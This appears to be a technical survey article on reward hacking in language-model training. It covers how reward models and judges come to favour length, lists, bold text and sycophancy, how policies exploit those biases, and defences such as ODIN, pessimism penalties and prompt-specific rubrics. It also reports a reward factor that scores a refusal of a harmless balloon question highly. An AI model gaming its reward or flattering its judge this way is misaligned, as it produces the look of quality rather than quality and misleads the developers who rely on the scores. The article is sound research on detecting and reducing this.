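# Prompt-specific criteria for reward models as a defence against reward hacking

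## Reward models, reward hacking and evaluation criteria

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in the later stages of building a chatbot. The language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. People then don't have to grade every answer by hand, but the policy learns to produce answers that score well, whether or not they are good.

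Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, give a hypothetical example of how that goes wrong. A student asks a chatbot to analyse Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a bulleted outline that looks systematic but contains little of the analysis the student needs. The better answers in the reward model's training data often contained lists, so the reward model learned to score lists higher, and the policy learned to write them. Lists, length and bold text are surface features, meaning properties that can change while the substance of an answer stays the same.

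Their remedy is to have a language model first write down what a good answer to the particular prompt needs, and then to score answers only against those criteria. For mathematics and code, it is often simpler to have a program check the answer. No program can do this for an essay on Napoleon, so the score has to come from a model's judgment.

### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually start by sampling two answers to the same prompt, showing both to a human labeller and recording which one the labeller prefers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

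To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the labellers made.

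The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the Napoleon prompt would not change the predicted choices, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A preference pair also records which answer won but not why. If the winning answer had a better argument and more bullet points, the reward model can fit the pair by rewarding either.

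Instead of training a scorer, developers can prompt a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to grade an answer or choose between two. This saves the cost of human labels, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy then trains towards another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. One clear advantage of a judge is that it can follow written criteria for evaluating an answer. When a judge's grades drive training, it serves as the reward model, so the term "reward model" covers both trained scorers and judges used this way.

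### What training does with the score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, so researchers often use best-of-n to study the effects of optimising a score without the compute that training requires.

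Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without using a separate scorer during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The pairs can come from people, or from a reward model or judge that ranked the answers beforehand. If a reward model or judge ranked them, its biases reach the policy through the pairs.

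Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each answer with its siblings. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), the reward model scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the groups of answers are large because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

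Suppose four answers to a prompt are equal in substance, but three score 6.0 and the fourth scores 6.1 because it contains a list. The mean is 6.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Dividing each answer's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the answer with the list an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The advantages would be the same if the list had added ten points instead of 0.1. So when the answers to a prompt are otherwise close, a slight bias in the reward model can determine the whole update. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. It would give the fourth answer an advantage of only 0.075, which still favours the list.

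### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, as the term is used here, happens when the policy raises its score while the quality that the score stands for stays the same or falls. Some authors define it more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term interchangeably with "overoptimization", which it defines as the regime where a higher score on the imperfect measure strictly lowers the true reward. If a policy's answers grow longer and score higher but get no better, it is hacking its reward by the first definition but not by the second.

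Quality is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for cases where the training score, which the policy is learning to raise, keeps climbing while an independent measure of quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against one of these trained models and scored each result with the 6-billion-parameter model. Papers call the training score the "proxy" and the 6-billion-parameter model's score the "gold score"; a plainer name for the latter is "reference score".

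The reference score first rose and then fell, under best-of-n as well as under reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in the reference score and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and on its training data. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the formula has the policy back where it began. They had chosen this form on data up to n = 1,000 before they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points.

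Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism that probably explains why quality falls instead of just levelling off. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score. Random noise in the score would not be enough to cause the fall. If the score is true quality plus noise, picking the highest-scoring answer selects partly for lucky noise, but when quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of every point gained on the score is still a real improvement. Gao and colleagues note that noise of this kind alone would never lower the reference score.

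### Win rates

The 6-billion-parameter model's scores were, by definition, the true measure of quality. Developers training a real chatbot have no such measure, so they have to estimate quality. One estimate is a reference score from stronger judges that take no part in the training. Another is the win rate, which is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model.

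AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

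The win rate can be gamed in the same way as a training score. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression. Dubois and colleagues model the judge's verdict as a logistic function of the sum of three terms, which represent the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They fit the terms to the verdicts, set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 51.6% and the concise one 41.9%. The correction also raised the rank correlation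 with Chatbot Arena, a site where human users compare anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction adjusts only for length. A policy that has learned to put everything in lists keeps that advantage, although Dubois and colleagues point out that one could add a term for lists to the same regression. The correction can also be exploited. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. A safeguard in the released version lowers that to 12.2%. The win rate also still depends on a language model's judgments. If that judge resembles the one that supplied the training score, the two may miss the same flaws, and a rise in both scores is then weaker evidence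 of improvement than it appears.

### Criteria, fixed and prompt-specific

The standard precaution against reward hacking is to penalise KL divergence from the starting policy during training, so that the policy stays near the kinds of answers for which the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, in that the policy reached no better reference score at a given distance from the starting policy than it would have without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Another approach is to collect more comparisons, which helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive a law in which the achievable gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the policy is free to move far enough to use them. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand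 comparisons to a million would multiply the achievable gain by about 1.4. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, fit the law closely.

Written criteria are meant to change what kind of thing the score measures, which neither approach does. A criterion is one written requirement that an answer can meet or fail, such as "the answer states when Napoleon ruled". A rubric is the list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge uses to score an answer.

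Fixed criteria are the same for every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the example of Constitutional AI, a training method that applies principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Another fixed criterion would be "the answer is clear and well organised". Prompt-specific criteria, also called context-aware, dynamic or instance-specific criteria, apply to only one prompt. For the student's question, one might be "the answer explains how the Napoleonic Code shaped civil law outside France".

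The bulleted outline passes the criterion about clarity and organisation, perhaps more easily than a real essay would. It should fail the prompt-specific criterion, because a bullet that reads "Napoleonic Code" doesn't explain anything about civil law outside France. The method is meant to produce this result. Gupta and colleagues argue that explicit criteria restrict the reward model to the features named in them, which prevents it from rewarding unstated ones such as the presence of a list.

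There are reasons to doubt this defence even without experiments. The judge that decides whether an answer "explains" something is itself a language model, so tidy formatting might still sway it. A policy could also learn to earn the point with one confident sentence about the Napoleonic Code, without improving the rest of the essay. Baldo and colleagues also object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a reward model trained on preferences can pick up qualities that nobody managed to put into words. For clinical counselling, one of the areas they work in, they cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly with each other when they rate chatbot answers using a shared rubric.

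Criteria written for each prompt may make the score harder to game, or the policy may learn to game the criteria instead.

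## Why reward models favour lists and long answers

A reward model picks up its bias towards lists and length from its training labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer of two answers won in three preference datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where human labellers compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% of the time in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the winner. It won 63.1% of the time in RLCD, a dialogue dataset in which a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one worse.

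*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

Language models used as judges seem to favour long answers more than people do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the answers users preferred on Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words, against 160 for the ones they rejected. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chose the winners, the averages were 325 and 239. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different prompts and answers. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, while people did not.

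These counts show only that the feature and the win tend to occur together. They don't show that the labellers were wrong, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed, and the models that write lists may also be more capable.

### How a preference becomes a weight

Suppose a reward model can see only whether an answer contains a list. It gives a score of $w$ to an answer with a list and zero to an answer without one. When both answers have a list, or neither does, their scores are equal and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 50% whatever $w$ is, so these pairs don't affect the fit. In the other pairs, the formula predicts that the list wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. If the list wins 70% of them, the best fit sets this probability to 0.7, which gives

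$$w = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

For the 65.5% in the Skywork data, the weight would be 0.64.

The reward model applies this weight to every prompt. Suppose three-quarters of the pairs come from how-to questions, where the list wins 85% of the time, and a quarter come from essay prompts like the one about Napoleon, where it wins only 25%. The list still wins 70% overall, so the weight is 0.85. Separate fits would give weights of +1.73 for how-to questions and −1.10 for essays. The shared weight therefore rewards lists in essays, although labellers reject them there three times out of four.

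A measure of quality would remove the reward model's weight on lists if lists win only because they tend to appear in better answers. For example, the answer with the list might be better in 75 of 100 pairs, and labellers might pick the better answer 90% of the time regardless of format. The list would then win 67.5 of those 75 pairs and 2.5 of the other 25, again a total of 70. If the reward model also has a measure of which answer is better, the weight on lists falls to zero, because the list no longer helps to predict the winner.

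The weight on lists stays above zero if labellers like lists for their own sake. If they choose the list 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, the weight settles at $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, however well the model measures quality.

The weight on lists also remains if the measure of quality is unreliable. If the measure identifies the better answer in only 80% of the 100 pairs above, the weight drops only from 0.85 to 0.71, because a list is still evidence of the quality that the measure misses. Real reward models probably measure quality unreliably too. The one that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT agreed with the human label in only 61.5% of pairs, although some of the disagreement must come from noise in the labels.

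A real reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt, so it could learn one weight for how-to questions and another for essays. But it may make little use of the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems, first with the question and then without it. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution without selection. Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, disturbed the scores more than deleting it did. So the model used the question when it had one, but it could rank the solutions almost as well from their text alone. A mathematical solution usually restates much of its question, so the result may not carry over to essays.

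### What trained reward models prefer

A trained reward model can be much more biased than the labels it was trained on. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score. It was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its labels had the weakest preference for length.

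The training record suggests why reward models favour long answers. For most pairs of answers, the difference between the two scores stayed close to zero throughout, so the model learned little from them. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer answer the higher score. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns easy enough for these models to learn. They had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the exact correlations are out of date.

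Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues deleted every sample that contained a list from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. The researchers then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. When similar pairs for bold text made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose the bold version in 88% of test pairs, up from 57.5%.

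In the worked example, pairs that don't differ in their use of lists have no influence on the weight, so a few one-sided pairs can set it almost alone. Deleting lists from the training data is therefore a fragile defence, because the bias can return if a few are missed.

To make the test pairs, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern, such as a list or bold text, and removed the pattern while keeping everything else. They made 200 pairs for each pattern. This removes the main doubt about the label counts, because both versions have the same substance and any consistent preference must come from the format. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the list in 76% of pairs, the one with bold text in 90% and the one with a link in 87%. Six open models chose the list in 50% to 93.5% of pairs. One of the six was a version of another, retrained with extra data meant to remove several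 other biases. It chose the list in 84% of pairs, compared with 68.5% for the original.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is debatable because a list can make the same content easier to use. An edited pair shows how much a feature changes the score, but we can't call that change an error without knowing what people think of the two versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain version, so that both answers in a pair were machine-rewritten. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude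 3.7 Sonnet).

Across all five features, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so reward models disagreed with them least on this feature, in only about 15% of pairs.

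The list test used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, many of which probably suit a list, so the votes are weak evidence about essays. Given these votes, though, a reward model that favours lists may be right about the typical prompt. The preference does harm when the model applies it to prompts where a list is wrong, and when a policy takes it further than any labeller intended.

Edits can also change more than the intended feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also specifies at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information that a reader could reasonably prefer.

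In the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on this part for a reward model trained in the ordinary Bradley–Terry way on 40,000 pairs. The correlation between length and score was 0.488, and the model picked the right answer in 33.6% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model had only 2 billion parameters, so these figures show that the standard method still produces the bias, but they don't show how large the bias is in the strongest reward models of 2026.

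### How the policy exploits the preference

A policy can add a list or another paragraph to almost any answer, but it may lack the knowledge or skill to write, for example, a better analysis of Napoleon. If both changes raise the score, the policy is likely to learn to add lists and paragraphs first, because that is easier.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in score came from length. They trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method for chatbots at the time. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To control for length, they grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange figure may be higher because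 answers there were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues next discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may share the bias towards length, but that bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy on WebGPT and won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy fill the extra space with description, since repetitive padding would have taken it further from the starting model.

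Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with formatting. They had reward models rank a policy's answers and trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, already used lists and bold text heavily, and it used them even more after training. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no lists. The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to rank. One round of this on 20,000 prompts introduced about as much bias as a single offline run on 60,000, and further rounds added more.

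### Changing the training data

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards long answers from the labels by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the reward model's scores no longer correlated with length and the new policy wrote shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

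Another of their changes added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beat an answer to some other prompt, so that the reward model had to check whether the answer fitted the prompt. Although this change did not target length, it halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and accuracy rose by a point. The resulting policies had uneven results against ordinary PPO, winning 58% of comparisons on Stack Exchange, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

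Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs that teach the reward model to penalise a feature. They took a rejected answer, exaggerated the feature in it, and labelled it as worse than the original preferred answer. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the extra pairs had taught the model to penalise lists that people liked.

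### Separating the feature inside the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, leave the data alone and split the score in two. Their reward model has one output for quality, $r^Q$, and another for length, $r^L$. It uses the sum of the two to predict the labellers' choices. An extra term in the training loss pushes everything related to length into the second output:

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

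Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with it. Policy training then discards the length output and uses only the quality output. The length-controlled win rate similarly drops its length term.

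*ODIN* almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. When Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length, those trained with *ODIN* did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. A per-token penalty helped less, although they ran fewer experiments with it.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to formatting by counting list items and bold words instead of tokens. In one version, preference for the list fell from 92.5% to 53% of edited pairs and preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, while accuracy on other pairs stayed about the same. Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy.

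However, someone has to choose the feature in advance, and the quality output loses any real relationship between that feature and quality along with the bias. If longer answers really are better on average, an output with no correlation to length can't reflect that.

Duan and colleagues try to avoid having to name the feature. An ordinary reward model describes an answer internally with a long list of numbers, and its final layer adds them up with positive and negative weights. Theirs computes

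$$r = \theta^{\top}\Phi$$

where $\theta$ contains the strengths of about a thousand factors in one answer, and $\Phi$ contains one weight per factor, shared by all prompts and answers. Neither can be negative. Training also pulls both towards zero unless they help to explain the labels. The hope is that factors reflecting an accidental pattern will end up with almost no weight.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%. The reward model still gave the higher score to the longer, better-formatted wrong answer nearly two times in three. Formatting may account for some of the remaining errors.

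Duan and colleagues also trained a policy with this method. Two experts judged only 50 pairs of answers, preferring the trained policy's answers in 51% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 31%. The study didn't compare the policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, so the result doesn't show how much the new method contributed.

One of the factors inspected activates on refusals. Among the test answers, it activated most strongly on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its weight is positive and the same for every prompt, so it raises the score of that refusal just as it would for a refusal to help with something dangerous.

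### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimism lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, where reward models are least reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. They then subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward model's score. The error is larger on unusual answers, so a policy or best-of-n procedure gains less from strange answers that happen to score well.

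The penalty was tested with best-of-n selection on problems with checkable answers, using a model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% when choosing among 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. On a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward model alone dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the penalty limited the fall to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer did better than either method, at 22.1%.

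In one case, a wordy solution with numbered steps and a wrong result ranked near the top of 1,000 answers until the penalty moved it close to the bottom. Yu and colleagues think the penalty caught this solution because it ignored the required answer format. That helped here, but it means the penalty can respond to format. It would do little against the bulleted outline about Napoleon, because bulleted outlines are among the most familiar chatbot answers. An unusually good essay might lose points. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to write bad answers that look familiar.

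All of these corrections try to separate a feature from quality across all prompts. *ODIN* removes a correlation measured across many prompts, the non-negative model gives each factor one weight for all prompts, and pessimism penalises every answer for unfamiliarity. In the worked example, the right weight for lists was +1.73 for how-to questions and −1.10 for essays. Setting the weight to zero for both would stop the reward model from favouring lists in essays, but also in instructions, where they help. A network that reads the prompt could still learn the difference, but only if the labels contain enough pairs of each kind.

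Grading answers on separate attributes may reduce some of the bias towards formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that the labels in UltraFeedback favoured formatting less than those in the other datasets they examined. They suggest that this is because GPT-4 graded each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of the four grades decided the winner. A reward model that scores several such attributes was also almost neutral on lists, choosing the version with a list 50.5% of the time, but it chose the version with bold text 98% of the time. Those attributes were the same for every prompt, and none specified what a particular answer should contain.

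## How criteria are written for a prompt and turned into a score

*CARMO* adds that missing detail with a generator, the language model that writes the criteria for each prompt before a judge scores the answers.

Gupta and colleagues tell the generator to list the factors a person would use to evaluate an answer objectively. It must phrase each factor as a detailed question and may include length only if the prompt specifies a length. For the prompt "How do I dispose of my dead hamster?", the generator wrote seven criteria, including whether the answer mentions legal rules on disposing of pets, is considerate towards the owner and suggests safe methods. For a prompt that requests a function in the programming language Rust, the criteria cover empty inputs and unnecessary memory use.

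The score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$S(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_j\, s_j(x, y)$$

Here $s_j$ is the answer's score on criterion $j$ and $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight. To choose between two answers, the method compares their sums.

The instructions that Gupta and colleagues gave the judge don't use this formula, and the paper gives no values for the weights. In the standard version, the judge receives the criteria, writes feedback and then gives one overall verdict. In a more detailed version for single answers, the judge also scores each criterion, but still decides the overall score itself. This weakens the claim that criteria restrict the score to the features they name, because a judge that gives an overall verdict, unlike a sum of separate verdicts, can take anything into account.

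For example, the generator wrote four criteria (accuracy, clarity, conciseness and relevance) for the question "How many ounces are there in a pint?" One answer was 16, and the other was 16 in the USA and 20 in the UK. The judge preferred the second, partly because it was "more comprehensive". That choice is defensible because the extra fact is useful, but comprehensiveness was not one of the criteria.

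### One call or two

In the single-call version of *CARMO*, the model writes the criteria, assesses the answers and gives a verdict in one call. In the two-call version, the model first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then applies them to the answers in a second call.

The single-call version uses less compute, but it writes new criteria every time it runs, so it may judge one answer mainly on depth and another mainly on conciseness. In GRPO, where an answer's advantage depends on the scores of the other answers to the same prompt, these differences would affect training even if the answers were equally good. The model also sees the answers when it writes the criteria, so it could choose criteria that suit the answer it already prefers. Gupta and colleagues recommend two calls where consistency matters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-call version also scored higher on almost every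 part of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

### Distillation into smaller models

Calling a large model for every prompt and answer is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate how GPT-4 writes criteria and grades answers. They used the Feedback Collection, a public dataset of instructions with reference answers and other answers to grade. GPT-4 read each instruction and its reference answer and wrote the five most important criteria. It then graded an answer from 1 to 5 and wrote feedback on it. They fine-tuned the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 on these examples, first to write criteria and then to produce feedback and grades.

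*CARMO* describes the distilled models' results as close to GPT-4's. On HHH Alignment, a set of answer pairs that tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the larger distilled model averaged about 84%, while GPT-4 using *CARMO* reached about 90%. A distilled judge learns to reproduce GPT-4's grades whether or not they are right, so it probably inherits any preference GPT-4 has for length or formatting.

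### What the generator sees

A generator given only the prompt can write a criterion that requires a correct answer, but it may not be able to specify that answer. The accuracy criterion in the pint example is whether the response gives "the correct number of ounces", so the judge has to supply the number.

A model that writes criteria can include specific facts in them if it is given a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, giving the models each question and its reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, one essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. Even a judge with little medical knowledge can check whether an answer does this.

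The researchers also tested how much the reference answers helped. They trained policies on different rubrics and evaluated them on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on rubrics from a generator that had seen reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the generator hadn't seen them and 34.8% when people wrote the rubrics.

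Criteria can also repeat mistakes from their source. One chemistry question in the dataset asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". Its rubric includes a criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, that requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility. A wrong fact in a reference answer could become a criterion in the same way.

Researchers can also show the generator several answers to the same prompt. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it each prompt with four existing answers and asked for three to five criteria. The answers should help it find requirements that only some of them meet, but it may treat a difference in style as a difference in quality. If the best of four answers about Napoleon happens to be a list, for example, the generator may write a criterion that requires a structured overview. Other researchers train the generator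 to write better criteria.

### Verdicts and weights

For each criterion, the judge can answer yes or no, assign a grade, or compare answers. Shan and Shao describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse. If all the essays in a GRPO group explain the Napoleonic Code, they get the same verdict on that criterion, and the policy learns nothing from it about which explanation is best. Grades can separate the essays, but they leave more room for the judge's own preferences, because the difference between a 6 and a 7 is rarely written down. A compromise is to describe what each grade requires.

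Shen and colleagues compare every pair of answers on every criterion instead of giving each answer a numerical grade. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and an answer's result on a criterion is its average across comparisons with the other answers.

The generator usually assigns the weights too. Gunjal and colleagues asked it to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake), then converted the labels into numbers for training. The exact weights may matter little. In one set of runs, the policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, but using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Small differences here may be noise, because the full-rubric setup appears to have been run again in the comparison of reference answers, where it scored 35.9%.

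Shen and colleagues adjust the generator's weights during training. They first calculate, for each criterion $k$,

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the current answers' results on that criterion, after rescaling, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is the correlation between the results on criteria $k$ and $\ell$. A criterion on which all the answers do equally well gets zero. If two criteria rank the answers in the same way, both lose weight, which reduces double counting. The final weights combine these values with the generator's.

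The adjustment measures how well a criterion separates the answers, not whether the criterion is a good one. If half the answers are lists, a criterion that favours lists will separate the answers very well. The original weights limit this effect only if the generator gave such a criterion a low weight.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, a formula combines the verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts $v_j$, equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, the normalised weighted sum is

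$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

A criterion that describes a mistake has a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positively weighted criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. An answer that makes many mistakes can score below zero.

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights, which works because they made every weight positive for training. Their rubrics add points for avoiding misinformation instead of subtracting points for including it. Answers without misinformation therefore gain the points that answers with it would otherwise lose. As long as the judge interprets both wordings in the same way, the ranking stays the same, and so do the advantages in the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation.

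A pitfall's wording has to match the sign of its weight. The generator's instructions give pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. One pitfall in the chemistry rubric, weighted −1, says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds. Taken literally, this deducts a point from answers that avoid the mistake. Training uses a positive weight, which corrects the problem for this pitfall. But the pitfall for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks", so a positive weight would reward answers that leave out the warning unless someone rewrote the pitfall first.

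In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Gunjal and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. This method gave their strongest results overall. They found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

A judge that reads the whole rubric can notice when an answer meets every criterion but isn't coherent. It can also reward a tidy layout that no criterion mentions. Using a formula to combine the verdicts on each criterion prevents the judge from adding points for layout directly, although layout may still influence the verdicts. If the formula is a sum, an answer can make up for a missing analysis with points for minor details. Conjunctive aggregation avoids this by giving credit only when an answer meets several criteria together.

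### Cost and variation

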